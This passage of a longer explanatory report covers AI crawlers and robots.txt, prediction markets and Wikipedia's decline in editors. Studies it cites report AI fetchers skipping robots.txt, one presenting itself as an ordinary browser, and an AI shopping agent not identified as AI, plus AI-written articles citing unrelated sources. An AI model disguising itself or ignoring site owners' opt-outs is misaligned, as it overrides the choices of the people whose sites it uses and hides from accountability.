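In 1994 Martijn Koster, a Dutch software developer, proposed that website owners use a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that visit pages automatically, to avoid certain pages. Owners can address the request to particular crawlers or to all of them, but the file cannot stop a crawler whose operator ignores it. Test designers rely on a similar request when they add markers asking AI developers not to train on their questions.

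Search engines had good reason to comply with robots.txt, since they depended on websites and sent them visitors in return. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, formalised the convention in 2022 but left it voluntary. The standard says the rules are "not a form of access authorization". Three in four of the world's top sites now publish a robots.txt file, according to *75% of the web uses robots.txt* by Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping services.

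AI companies changed the bargain because they can train models on a site's text without sending it readers. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text covered by restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5% in major training collections, and to over a quarter for text from the best-maintained sites.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested whether crawlers obeyed the file. The researchers put four versions on one busy university website for two weeks each, starting with a permissive one. Compliance averaged 62% when the rule was to wait 30 seconds between pages, 31% when crawlers were confined to one part of the site, and 26% when they were banned altogether. Eight crawlers, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the last two rules. The 62% probably overstates the effect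 of the first rule, because many crawlers already waited that long before it was introduced.

For the total ban, the researchers measured the share of a crawler's requests that went to the robots.txt file itself, the only thing it could still fetch. The results varied enormously:

| Crawler | Operator | Promised to obey? | Compliance with total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
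| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 3% |

Applebot's score may be unfair. According to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows the rules for Google's crawler when a file does not mention Applebot, and this file gave Google's crawler full access. The study also covers only one institution and mainly crawlers that identify themselves.

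Known Agents, a company that sells tools for managing crawlers, reports a far higher compliance rate of 98.5% across its customers' sites in *The Agentic Web Index*. The difference may be partly due to how much the files restrict. Kim and colleagues found that every crawler complied on three other sites whose files closed only two minor sections. Crawlers seem to obey most readily when their operators lose little by it, as the inequality would predict.

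AI assistants have since added another kind of visit, fetching a page to answer a user's question. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) sent questions to several companies' services between September and November 2026 and recorded the requests that reached their own test sites. Anthropic's program had requested robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of the pages it fetched. The researchers saw no request for the file from OpenAI's program or xAI's. A program that never reads the file cannot follow it, but the study did not observe any program breaking a ban, because the test sites allowed all crawlers.

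OpenAI's program was ChatGPT-User, which had scored 100% in early 2025. OpenAI now argues that because a human starts each visit, robots.txt rules "may not apply". This is a reasonable reading of a convention written for automatic crawlers, but it is also convenient for OpenAI. xAI's program sent a median of six requests per question and presented itself as an ordinary web browser, so a site owner would struggle to know whom to complain to. Neither company risks much by skipping robots.txt, even though OpenAI is easy to identify.

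### Who replaces goodwill?

Some site owners now block crawlers instead of asking them to stay away. Liu and Savage (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many of the artists lacked the technical knowledge or control over their sites to use them. Blocking by an intermediary, a company whose servers stand between the site and its visitors, gave stronger protection. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, one of the largest intermediaries, has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. It also supports cryptographic signatures that let a crawler prove its identity, much as DKIM does for email.

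Intermediaries increasingly make the requests as well. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Between 0.7% and 3.8% of the sites in each country opted out of AI training. In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs came from platform defaults, mainly that of Shoptet, which hosts online shops. Settings that were on by default were active on 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while those that owners had to switch on were active on at most 2.1%. Many of the shop owners may not know that they have expressed a preference.

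The law may give these signals more force. Since 2019, EU copyright law has let rights holders reserve their works from automated text and data mining "by machine-readable means", and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect those reservations. Courts have not settled what counts as a valid reservation. A Budapest court accepted robots.txt in a case about a search engine, while an Amsterdam court found that a file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient. In the United States, an appeals court in August 2026 lifted a temporary order that a retailer had won against an AI shopping agent working inside customers' accounts, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). The dispute centred on the developer's choice not to identify the agent as an AI agent.

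In late October 2026 Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a shared opt-out from AI training, which a site owner can set once instead of listing every company's crawler. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the proposal. The companies did not wait for the IETF to finish its own work on the subject, which had begun nearly two years earlier (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). OpenAI describes its support as voluntary and aims to implement the signal in the coming months. Microsoft will stop honouring two older signals on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them must switch or lose their opt-out (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). The new signal mainly concerns training, so it would not by itself settle whether an assistant should read robots.txt before fetching a page for a user.

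## Did prediction markets keep their purpose when the public began to trade?

The Iowa researchers opened their market in 1988 to see whether traders could forecast an election better than pollsters, who had just failed to predict Jesse Jackson's victory in Michigan's Democratic caucus. *Bad Bets* (Saunders, 2026) explains that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and similar contracts, historically permitted only prediction markets with research value. *Prediction markets* (Gerlacher and Cohen, 2026), an industry overview from the American Institute for Boys and Men, reports that PredictIt, a later site for political forecasts, got permission in 2014 by limiting each market to 5,000 traders, who could each put in at most $850.

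### Paying for a forecast

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wanted to use market prices to make decisions. Suppose a city is considering a tram line and cares about commuting times. It opens two markets, one forecasting the average commute if the city builds the line and the other if it does not, and it cancels all trades in the market whose condition is not met. If traders expect 31 minutes with the line and 35 without, the city builds it. Hanson proposed running whole governments this way and called the system futarchy. Citizens would vote on the goals, and the government would adopt the policies traders expected to achieve them. One weakness is that traders may expect shorter commutes with the line because the city would build it only in good times, when it would also be repairing its roads.

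Hanson also advised a Pentagon project that in 2003 let experts on the Middle East bet $100 on political and economic events there. Two senators accused the Pentagon of offering terrorism futures, and it scrapped the project.

In a market of only twenty experts, someone who knows something may be unable to trade, because an ordinary exchange matches buyers with sellers and nobody may want the other side of the bet. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that perfectly rational traders who start from the same beliefs would never bet against each other, because each would take an offer to bet as a sign that the other knows something.

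Hanson's solution, the logarithmic market scoring rule, supplies the missing partner. A program stands ready to trade with anyone at any time. A share in an outcome pays 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not. The program counts q_i, the number of shares it has sold in each outcome i, and computes

C = b ln(sum of exp(q_i / b))

where b is a number the sponsor chooses. A buyer pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The current price of outcome i is exp(q_i / b) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes, so the prices always add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities.

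With two outcomes and b = 100, both prices start at 0.50 and C starts at 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3. Someone who buys 50 shares in the first outcome raises C to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1), or about 97.4, and pays the difference, about 28.1. The first outcome's price rises to about 0.62. If that outcome happens, the shares pay 50 and the buyer gains about 21.9.

That gain equals b × ln(new price / old price), and the same formula applies to every trade if the outcome happens. It gives traders a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the chance is 80% does best by buying from 0.50 until the price reaches 0.80, for an expected gain of about 19.3. The formula also limits the sponsor's loss. If one trader moves the price from 0.50 to 0.62 and another moves it on to 0.80, their gains add up to 100 × ln(0.80 / 0.50), the same as one person would earn by making the whole move. Since no price can exceed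 1, the sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln(1 / 0.50), or 69.3, however many people trade. A larger b makes the price steadier but raises the sponsor's maximum loss. With b = 1,000, the same 50 shares would move the price only to 0.51, and the sponsor could lose up to 693.

False identities don't help a trader, because C depends only on the total number of shares sold. Someone who splits a purchase among ten accounts pays the same as someone who uses one. So the rule would still work with weak identity checks, which damaged Usenet and email. Its drawback is that somebody has to want the answer enough to pay for it.

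### Gamblers in place of a sponsor

Kalshi, which got its CFTC licence in 2020, and Polymarket, which launched that year and takes payment in cryptocurrency, have no such sponsor. They use order books, lists of the prices at which people offer to trade. If one person offers 60 cents for "Yes" and another offers 40 cents for "No", the exchange collects the dollar and later pays it to whoever was right, so the winner gains what the loser loses. On Kalshi's market in petrol prices, a person who accepts someone else's offer also pays a fee of between 7 cents and $1.75 per 100 contracts. Traders on an order book that charges fees therefore lose money as a group, whereas traders using Hanson's rule can all profit at the sponsor's expense.

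Professional firms called market makers post many of the offers, and they risk trading with people who have newer information. If news breaks that a basketball star is injured, anyone who sees it first can buy at the old price before the firm withdraws its offer. Trading with ordinary customers makes the risk worthwhile. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, cite models from the 1980s in which uninformed traders improve a market's accuracy by giving informed ones somebody to trade with. An expert will spend a week studying a question only if other people are willing to take the losing side. On this argument, gamblers' losses now fund the forecast, which should improve as more gamblers join.

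But a sponsor chooses the question, whereas gamblers bet on whatever they enjoy, which is mostly sport. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* reports that the two exchanges' combined volume was roughly $24 billion in April 2026, compared with under $5 billion seven months earlier. Since July 2024, sport has made up 80% of volume on Kalshi and 39% on Polymarket, while politics has made up 4% and 32%. In May 2026, sport's share at Kalshi was about 87%, according to Gerlacher and Cohen.

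Trading volumes overstate what people risk. Pew counts every contract at the $1 it might pay, so someone who spends 5 cents on a long shot adds a full dollar to the volume. Gerlacher and Cohen cite an estimate that customers of American prediction markets staked about $2 billion in March 2026, a month when Kalshi alone had almost $10 billion in sports volume. New York's legal sportsbooks took $2.3 billion in bets that month. By one estimate, prediction markets had about 27% of legal American sports betting during the World Cup last summer, up from 9% at the start of the year, though prediction markets and sportsbooks count bets differently (Popper and Cresswell, 2026, *Prediction markets Swell to 27% of sports bets during World Cup*).

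Sport displaced politics abruptly, and a regulator's decision to stand aside explains the timing better than growth in the number of traders does. Around the 2024 election, politics made up 90% of Kalshi's volume, and Kalshi had no sports contracts. It filed its first one, on the Super Bowl winner, on 23 January 2025, three days after a change of president brought new leadership to the CFTC. The agency asked for a pause and more documents but took no action. Exchanges can launch a product by certifying that it follows the rules, without waiting for approval. They used to certify about five event contracts a year, and in 2025 they certified about 1,600.

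### Who trades, and who loses?

Surveys disagree about how many people take part. A poll by Gerlacher and Cohen's institute found that 3% of Americans had used Kalshi in the previous six months, far below the share who reported using Polymarket in Huang and Dahlke's survey. The two questions differ, but the lower figure seems more believable because there are doubts about how carefully people answered Huang and Dahlke's survey. In the institute's poll, the figure for men aged 18 to 24 was 7%. Crane and Strumpf obtained anonymised records from Kalshi and found that 86% of its election traders in 2024 were men and half were under 30.

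Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* used Polymarket's public trading records to follow 11,989 accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026. The median account made 46 trades on 10 days, spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2. About 9% lost more than $1,000 and 7% gained more than $1,000. Pew sampled accounts that had recently traded on ten popular events, so occasional users are probably under-represented. One person may also hold several accounts.

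Another widely repeated set of figures is much worse for customers, with a median return of −8% on prediction markets and −5% at sportsbooks. It comes from a research note by the investment bank Citizens JMP Securities, dated 23 March 2026 and summarised in Chepkova's (2026) *Only $500K+ Traders Make Money on Prediction Markets, Report Finds*. The bank's analysts used records from July 2025 to mid-March 2026 supplied by Juice Reel, a service that people connect to their betting accounts to track wins and losses. Only customers who had traded more than $500,000 made money, with a median return of 2.6%. Blockport's *Prediction market users lose more than sports bettors* reports a median of −1.5% for customers who had traded between $100,000 and $500,000 and −7.2% for those between $1,000 and $10,000. Customers below $100 lost more than a quarter of their money.

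People who track their bets are not typical gamblers, and Chepkova notes that the data lean towards active users. The note's best evidence is therefore its comparison of the same customers across both kinds of service. Their median return was about +1% at sportsbooks and −6% on prediction markets. They may have placed riskier bets on prediction markets, which could explain the gap. Another plausible explanation is that sportsbooks limit customers who win too often, while prediction markets let them stay and trade against everyone else.

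Kalshi called an earlier Citizens report "flat-out wrong" and accused Juice Reel of extortion. The report had found that the worst-performing quarter of users lost about 28 cents of every dollar in their first three months, against 11 cents at betting apps. Kalshi withdrew the extortion accusation within hours, according to Slashdot's *Kalshi Claims 'Extortion,' Then Recants in Feud Over User Losses*. The trades Kalshi releases are anonymous, so outsiders can't use them to work out each customer's results. Kalshi could settle much of the argument by publishing those results.

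Pew's results for its heaviest users seem to contradict the bank's finding, probably because the two studies sort people differently. Among accounts with at least 1,000 trades, 33% lost more than $1,000 and 27% gained that much. But a thousand trades at Pew's average of about $6 comes to $6,000, far below $500,000, so most of these accounts belong with the bank customers who lost money. Their typical loss of $140 is still smaller than the bank's figures imply, perhaps because Polymarket charged no fees on most of its markets until recently.

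Whichever estimate is more accurate, money moves from many small accounts to a few large ones. Chepkova cites an analysis of about 1.7 million Polymarket addresses in which roughly 70% had lost money and fewer than 0.04% had received more than 70% of the gains.

### Are the prices accurate?

If gamblers' losses pay for information, prices should be accurate where many people trade. Crane and Strumpf tested this on the 2024 American election using the Brier score. The score is the squared difference between a forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Over the last month of the presidential race, Polymarket scored 0.166 and Kalshi 0.185. The best forecast based on polls, Nate Silver's, scored 0.241.

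This is weaker evidence than it looks. Kalshi's price for a Trump victory averaged about 57%, while the polling models stayed near 50%. A steady forecast of 57% scores 0.185 if Trump wins and 0.325 if he loses, while a steady 50% scores 0.25 either way. If a small number of votes had gone differently, the same prices would have ranked last. Trump won all seven battleground states, so Kalshi's better scores there are not seven separate successes.

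The trading records also show who set the price. Customers who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the politics of their home areas had no relation to which side they took. This matches the explanation Forsythe and his colleagues gave for the accuracy of the Iowa market, which they credited to a minority of unbiased traders. Kalshi's 2024 election markets had more than 10,000 times the volume of the Iowa markets in those early studies, so Crane and Strumpf have shown that the explanation can hold at a much larger scale.

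The exception was Kalshi's markets on 24 races for the House of Representatives, which drew $236,000 in total, or less than $10,000 each. Kalshi did worse on these races than the polling model from FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting site, scoring 0.241 to the model's 0.192. The researchers say this could be bad luck, since the data cover only six days of trading in one election. But it fits the idea that prices are accurate only when enough money is traded, and it means that a huge exchange can still give poor forecasts on questions that few people want to bet on.

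However, *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 campaign, in which PredictIt, with its $850 limit, predicted 93% of outcomes correctly, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket. Large exchanges list many obscure and closely balanced questions, which would lower their percentage even if their prices were better. Crane and Strumpf compared the same races on the same days and found PredictIt slightly worse than Kalshi in two battleground states and about equal in two Senate races. The evidence doesn't show that small stakes make prices better, although *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that much of the older evidence for accuracy comes from markets with tight limits.

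Elections are rare, so it helps to look at calibration, or whether events priced at 70 cents happen about 70% of the time. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) measured calibration using 353 million trades on both exchanges up to the end of 2025. Sports prices in the last two days before a result were close to correct. Political prices stayed too near 50%. Le estimated that a political contract trading at 70 cents a week ahead has about an 83% chance of paying out. This estimate comes from raising the odds to the power of 1.83, the fitted slope, which turns odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1, into about 4.7 to 1.

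On Kalshi, large political trades were made at prices even less accurate than those of small trades, which counts against the view that large traders bring better information. The pattern did not hold reliably on Polymarket, and Le attributes about half of the raw variation in the slopes to noise. Kalshi's economic forecasts look better. Crane and Strumpf cite a 2026 study in which its prices predicted inflation and unemployment figures at least as well as a survey of professional forecasters.

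### Changing the result

Economists used to worry little about manipulation. Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that someone who pushes a price away from the truth offers easy profits to better-informed traders, which attracts more of them and can make the price more accurate. But their argument assumes that traders can't change the event itself, and a manipulator who can change it has no reason to fear informed traders.

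*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found signs of manipulation around a Polymarket contract that pays out if Bitcoin rises over five minutes. In the median five-minute period, people traded about 105,000 of these one-dollar contracts, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the contract launched in February 2026, the net flow of orders on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. When the result was in doubt, about a quarter of the resulting price movement reversed within ten seconds, which real news would not cause. Someone holding the contract could apparently buy enough Bitcoin at the last moment to win the bet, then let the price fall back.

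In the 10% of periods with the most unusual last-second trading, outcomes with a market probability of at least 90% failed to happen 34% of the time when the late trading went against them. In normal periods, they failed to happen 1% of the time. Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million in the unusual periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

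In August Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, and soon the average covered the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. The accounts that the researchers flagged made $7.4 million in the suspect periods during the 79 days before the switch, and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Accounts chosen for past winnings would do worse later even if they had only been lucky, but the last-second orders on Binance also largely disappeared. Polymarket had announced the change two weeks after Bloomberg reported the study, and it did not have to identify or punish anyone to fix the problem.

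Gerlacher and Cohen describe a Polymarket user who held a heat source near a temperature sensor at a Paris airport to win a bet on the weather. Averaging would not have helped in that case. Traders on the Iowa market could not have changed the result of a presidential election to win their bets, which paid only a few dollars.

Insider trading is a different kind of problem, because it makes prices more accurate. According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), six newly created accounts made about $1.2 million by buying shares, some at 10 cents, shortly before Iran attacked Israel in October 2024. In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged an American soldier with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket, the first such indictment in the United States. The profit in such trades comes from the people on the other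 side. If they come to expect insiders, they may stop trading, and the market would lose the money that attracts honest experts. Governments also have reason to fear that public prices will reveal military plans.

In the deterrence inequality, the gain from cheating has risen from a few dollars to hundreds of thousands, and cheaters can hide their identity by opening a new account. According to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026), a CFTC rule that takes effect on 29 January 2027 will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities. But the CFTC does not regulate Polymarket's international exchange, where both the Iran and Bitcoin trades took place.

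### Is it gambling?

American states license and tax sports betting, and most set the minimum age at 21. Kalshi accepts customers from 18 and operates in states that ban sports betting. Kalshi argues that its contracts are swaps, a kind of financial contract that only the CFTC may regulate. Federal law covers contracts on events "associated with a financial, commercial, or economic consequence", and a championship has such consequences for teams and advertisers. The CFTC now agrees, and also relies on a 1905 Supreme Court decision that protected trading in grain futures.

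The states answer that this reading would turn nearly any bet into a swap. Grain futures served farmers and millers who needed protection against price changes, and a 2010 law specifically let the CFTC ban contracts involving "gaming". Native American tribes add that they hold exclusive rights to sports betting under agreements with some states. In October the CFTC proposed that bets at a sportsbook are not swaps but sports contracts on an exchange are, according to the legal news service VitalLaw. Oddly, the same $10 bet on a team would then count as gambling at a sportsbook and as a financial contract on an exchange.

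In September 2024 a federal court in Washington gave Kalshi its first big victory by overturning the CFTC's ban on Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress, on the grounds that elections are not games. That reasoning does not obviously extend to sports contracts, and the states have won most of the early rulings on those. By Gerlacher and Cohen's count, the states had won 14 requests for temporary orders by spring 2026, and the exchanges had won two. The appeals courts then split, with the Third Circuit ruling for Kalshi against New Jersey in April and the Ninth Circuit ruling unanimously for Nevada in August.

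New Jersey asked the Supreme Court in September to decide the matter. By October, most other states, a tribe and the NFL had backed the request (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). Late that month the CFTC sued Utah to protect Kalshi from the state's gambling laws, and a day later Utah charged the company and its two founders with felonies (Vladeck, 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*).

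The CFTC approved its final rule on 4 December. In it, the agency claims exclusive authority over event contracts and no longer treats gaming alone as enough to prohibit one (Horney, 2026, *Kalshi Opposes SCOTUS Review of Prediction Markets, for Now*). The agency will judge whether a contract is against the public interest. Courts need not accept its view of its own powers, so the Supreme Court may still decide how far they extend.

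### What the early advocates wanted

In *The Promise of Prediction Markets* (2008), Hanson, Forsythe and other scholars, including the Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow, asked regulators to allow small-stakes markets run for research. Regulators later allowed Kalshi and Polymarket to run markets without keeping the stakes small.

Some early researchers are pleased with what the public markets can do. Eric Zitzewitz, who signed the 2008 statement, studied returns from 1880 to 2025 and found no sign that traders overpriced candidates of the left or the right. Koleman Strumpf was writing about New York's old election betting by 2004. He and Crane argue that PredictIt's forecasts were weaker in 2024 because its $850 limit stops well-informed traders from betting enough to correct the price. This suggests that the 2008 proposal would have protected customers but made forecasts somewhat less accurate.

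Both men studied elections, a small part of what Kalshi's customers now bet on. Their findings also don't bear on Hanson's larger aim of helping organisations choose between policies. That aim requires contracts on what would happen if a city built a tram line or a company dropped a product, which few people would probably trade for fun. Anyone who wants those forecasts will probably still have to pay for them, as Hanson assumed when he designed his scoring rule.

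## What happened to Wikipedia when millions began to edit?

Unlike prediction markets, which pay people for being right, Wikipedia pays its contributors nothing. It also publishes most of their changes before anyone has checked them, so it needs volunteers to undo damage as well as to write articles.

Wikipedia started with a handful of broad rules, such as writing from a neutral point of view and not copying other people's text. One rule, "Ignore all rules", told contributors to disregard any rule that got in the way of improving the encyclopedia, according to the P2P Foundation's *What's the nature of the Wikipedia bureaucracy?* The rules were wiki pages too, so anyone could propose a change by editing the page. Jimmy Wales settled disputes that nobody else could, and his authority rested mostly on custom. A programmer later created a "founder" account type for him, but a humorous essay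 on Wikipedia quotes a description of it as "largely a status symbol", because Wales already had similar powers through another role.

These arrangements suited a project with a few hundred active editors, as Wikipedia had in 2001. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports thousands by 2004 and a peak of 56,400 in March 2007, counting registered users of the English edition who made at least five edits that month.

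### Bots, policies and ranks

In 2006 vandals inserted references to the cartoon character Squidward into articles across Wikipedia. An administrator known as Tawker wrote a bot, a program that edits automatically, to find and undo these changes. By 2012 a more advanced bot, ClueBot NG, was undoing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds.

Punishing vandals would not have worked as well. People can edit without registering, so a ban barely affects a vandal, and the penalty S in the inequality g < q × S is close to zero. A bot that removes a joke before anyone reads it reduces the vandal's gain, g, instead.

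Bots catch only the crudest vandalism, so programmers also built tools that help volunteers work faster. Huggle lines up suspicious edits and lets the user approve or reject each one with a click. Twinkle adds buttons that revert someone's recent edits and send that person a ready-made warning.

A scandal pushed the community towards stricter rules. In 2005 a false biography linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations, and it stayed online for about four months. Wikipedia then stopped unregistered users from creating articles, and editors adopted a policy of deleting badly sourced, contentious claims about living people without waiting for discussion.

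Butler, Joyce and Pike (2008), in *Don't Look Now, But We've Created a Bureaucracy*, compared the word counts of the first and latest versions of Wikipedia's policies and found that some had become many times longer. They concluded that a site anyone can change need not stay unstructured, because people can use that freedom to build rules and procedures. Goldman (2009), in *Wikipedia and Rules Proliferation*, saw the same tendency in legislation such as the US Copyright Act. ArtsJournal's *Wikipedia Has Been Ensnared By Bureaucracy* later counted more than 50 official policies with nearly 150,000 words, plus over 450 guidelines and essays on conduct alone. Slate (2014) pointed out that even the "Ignore all rules" policy had acquired several essays on when to invoke it.

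Around the start of 2004, Wales handed most of his work as a judge to an Arbitration Committee. Editors now elect its members, who can ban people but do not decide what an article should say. Wikipedia also introduced levels of permission. An account must be four days old and have ten edits before its owner can publish a new article directly, and editing articles on the most disputed subjects requires 30 days and 500 edits. Only administrators, whom other editors approve, can delete pages or block users. Friedman and Resnick's model predicts this general distrust of newcomers.

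### Why did fewer newcomers stay?

The number of active editors began to fall after March 2007. Halfaker and colleagues wanted to know whether the community's defences were driving away useful people. They drew 100 newcomers at random from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three experienced Wikipedians examined each newcomer's first session of edits, without seeing the date, and sorted the newcomers into four groups:

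1. vandals, who meant to harm or offend;
2. people who did damage for fun;
3. people who meant well but contributed nothing useful;
4. people who made valuable contributions.

All five raters judged the same 100 newcomers and often disagreed about which group each one fit. But 93.6% of their ratings matched the raters' collective view on whether a newcomer belonged in the two well-meaning groups or the two harmful ones, so the study relied on that simpler division.

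The share of newcomers who were well-meaning fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then held roughly steady. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session tripled, from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share who came back to edit two to six months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover. Each half-year sample contained only about 80 well-meaning newcomers, so the two return rates represent about 20 people and 9 people. The trend over many years is more reliable than either rate.

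After adjusting for the year and how much someone had edited, well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted had about 0.6 times the odds of staying compared with those whose edits stood. Newcomers who received a message from another editor had about twice the odds of staying compared with those who didn't, although people who stay longer also have more time to receive one.

But reverts in the first session can explain only a small part of the fall. Suppose that 26% of newcomers without a reverted edit stayed in both periods. If a revert multiplied the odds of staying by 0.6, about 18% of those with a reverted edit would stay. Tripling the share with reverts would then lower the overall rate from 25.6% to about 24.6%, but the actual rate fell to 11.7%. Even if every newcomer with a reverted edit had left, the rate would still have been about 21%. The deletion of newcomers' articles, which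 the study counted separately, explains some of the rest, and later reverts or a colder atmosphere may too. Much of the decline remains unexplained. In the study's model, the odds of staying fall by about 45% a year even with reverts and deletions held constant.

Automated tools made rejection less personal. They accounted for none of the reverts of well-meaning newcomers in 2006 and 40% in 2010. By custom, a person who disagrees with a revert raises it on the article's discussion page, and the reverter replies. Editors who reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, compared with averages of 53% for users of the tool Twinkle and 7% for users of another tool, Huggle. Halfaker and colleagues also found 918 newcomers who had tried to start such a discussion with a bot. They estimate that a revert made with a tool does extra harm, but for well-meaning newcomers the estimate is so imprecise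 that the true effect could be close to zero.

The Reddit group NoSleep reminded beginners of its rules before they commented, whereas the Wikipedia tool Huggle helped experienced editors reject more beginners without necessarily teaching the beginners anything.

Newcomers also found it harder to change the rules. In 2005, Wikipedia introduced a formal process for proposing policies, and editors accepted 27 of that year's 217 proposals. In 2006 they accepted 24 of 348, and by 2011 there were only 16 proposals. Halfaker and colleagues analysed about 120,000 edits to existing rule pages. The odds that an edit was reverted were about 25% lower for each year the editor had been a member, and about 13% higher for each year Wikipedia had aged. Newer editors had more success with essays, which are not binding.

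### Was Wikipedia a special case?

The decline might have other causes. The easiest articles already existed, which left newcomers less to do, though Halfaker and colleagues reply that under 0.4% of articles had earned a "good" rating. Facebook and smartphones also spread at about the same time and may have drawn people away.

*Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, 2018) repeated much of the analysis on 769 wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom), many of them about television series or video games. The wikis started in different years, so the researchers could separate a wiki's age from the calendar date. They declined at similar ages, typically after three or four years of growth. If Facebook had been the cause, they should have declined at the same time.

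The Wikia wikis resembled Wikipedia in other ways too. Newcomers to older wikis were less likely to stay, and having an edit reverted reduced their odds of staying by almost as much as on Wikipedia. Long-standing members found it easier to change the rules. The researchers could not tell whether automated tools matter, because few of the wikis used bots to revert edits. They did not try to separate well-meaning newcomers from vandals, although they thought vandalism was rarer on Wikia than on Wikipedia.

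These results make it unlikely that Wikipedia's decline came from something peculiar to its culture or period. They also weaken the argument that its quality control caused the decline. Rejected edits were much less common on Wikia, and most wikis had no bots reverting edits, yet the typical wiki still declined. TeBlunthuis and his colleagues conclude in the paper that quality control helps to explain such declines. But in the Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018), TeBlunthuis writes that no existing research, including the team's own, explains the pattern satisfactorily. The second judgement fits the evidence better. The sample may also exaggerate the pattern, since it contains only the top 1% of wikis by number of contributors, and unusually popular groups often shrink later.

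Wikipedia's other large editions followed a similar course. The Signpost (2020), a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers produce, shows growth followed by decline in contributors to the eight largest language editions, even as readership rose. Shaw and Hill also found that a few people tend to hold on to power in many wikis, in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*

### Can better welcomes keep people?

In 2012 Wikipedia volunteers opened the Teahouse, a friendly forum where hosts answer beginners' questions. *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention* (Morgan and Halfaker, 2020) describes a controlled experiment in which some newcomers received an invitation to the Teahouse and others did not. The invited newcomers were more likely to keep editing.

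Most other attempts achieved less. The Wikipedia Adventure was a game that taught beginners to edit. The Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* reports that players loved it but contributed no more afterwards than people in the control group. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) reviews several other attempts. MoodBar, which let newcomers say how their editing was going and get a reply from an experienced editor, raised retention slightly. Personal welcomes from groups working on a particular subject slowed the drop in newcomers' editing, but generic invitations made it worse. Students who edited Wikipedia for university courses were more likely than comparable newcomers to be editing a year later, although this is weak evidence about people who arrive on their own.

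The largest experiment, on 27 non-English Wikipedias, tested a homepage that gives newcomers simple tasks and shows them where to get help. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023), written by the homepage's designers, reports modest gains. *"Newcomer Homepage" feature mostly fails to boost new editors* (Bayer, 2024) describes the same results as mostly null. Reversing the fall that Halfaker and colleagues measured would require more than doubling the share of newcomers who stay, and none of these trials came close. They added help but did not change the reverts, the permissions or the 150,000 words of policy.

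### Text written by AI

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, made it much easier to contribute something that looks like an encyclopedia article. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises a discussion in which Sage Ross, a longtime editor, said that volunteers used to judge strangers partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed knowledge of the subject. AI text passes that test whoever submits it. People promoting something also used to need some skill to imitate Wikipedia's neutral tone, and no longer do.

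Editors therefore have to check the sources. Ross said that current models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to connect a particular claim to a source that supports it. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes an article on the beetle species *Estola albosignata* that cited real but off-topic German and French sources. The French one was about a different creature. A bot can't remove such errors in five seconds. If an AI agent writes 20 articles overnight and a careful check takes an hour each, volunteers need 20 hours to check them, while the agent's owner has spent almost nothing.

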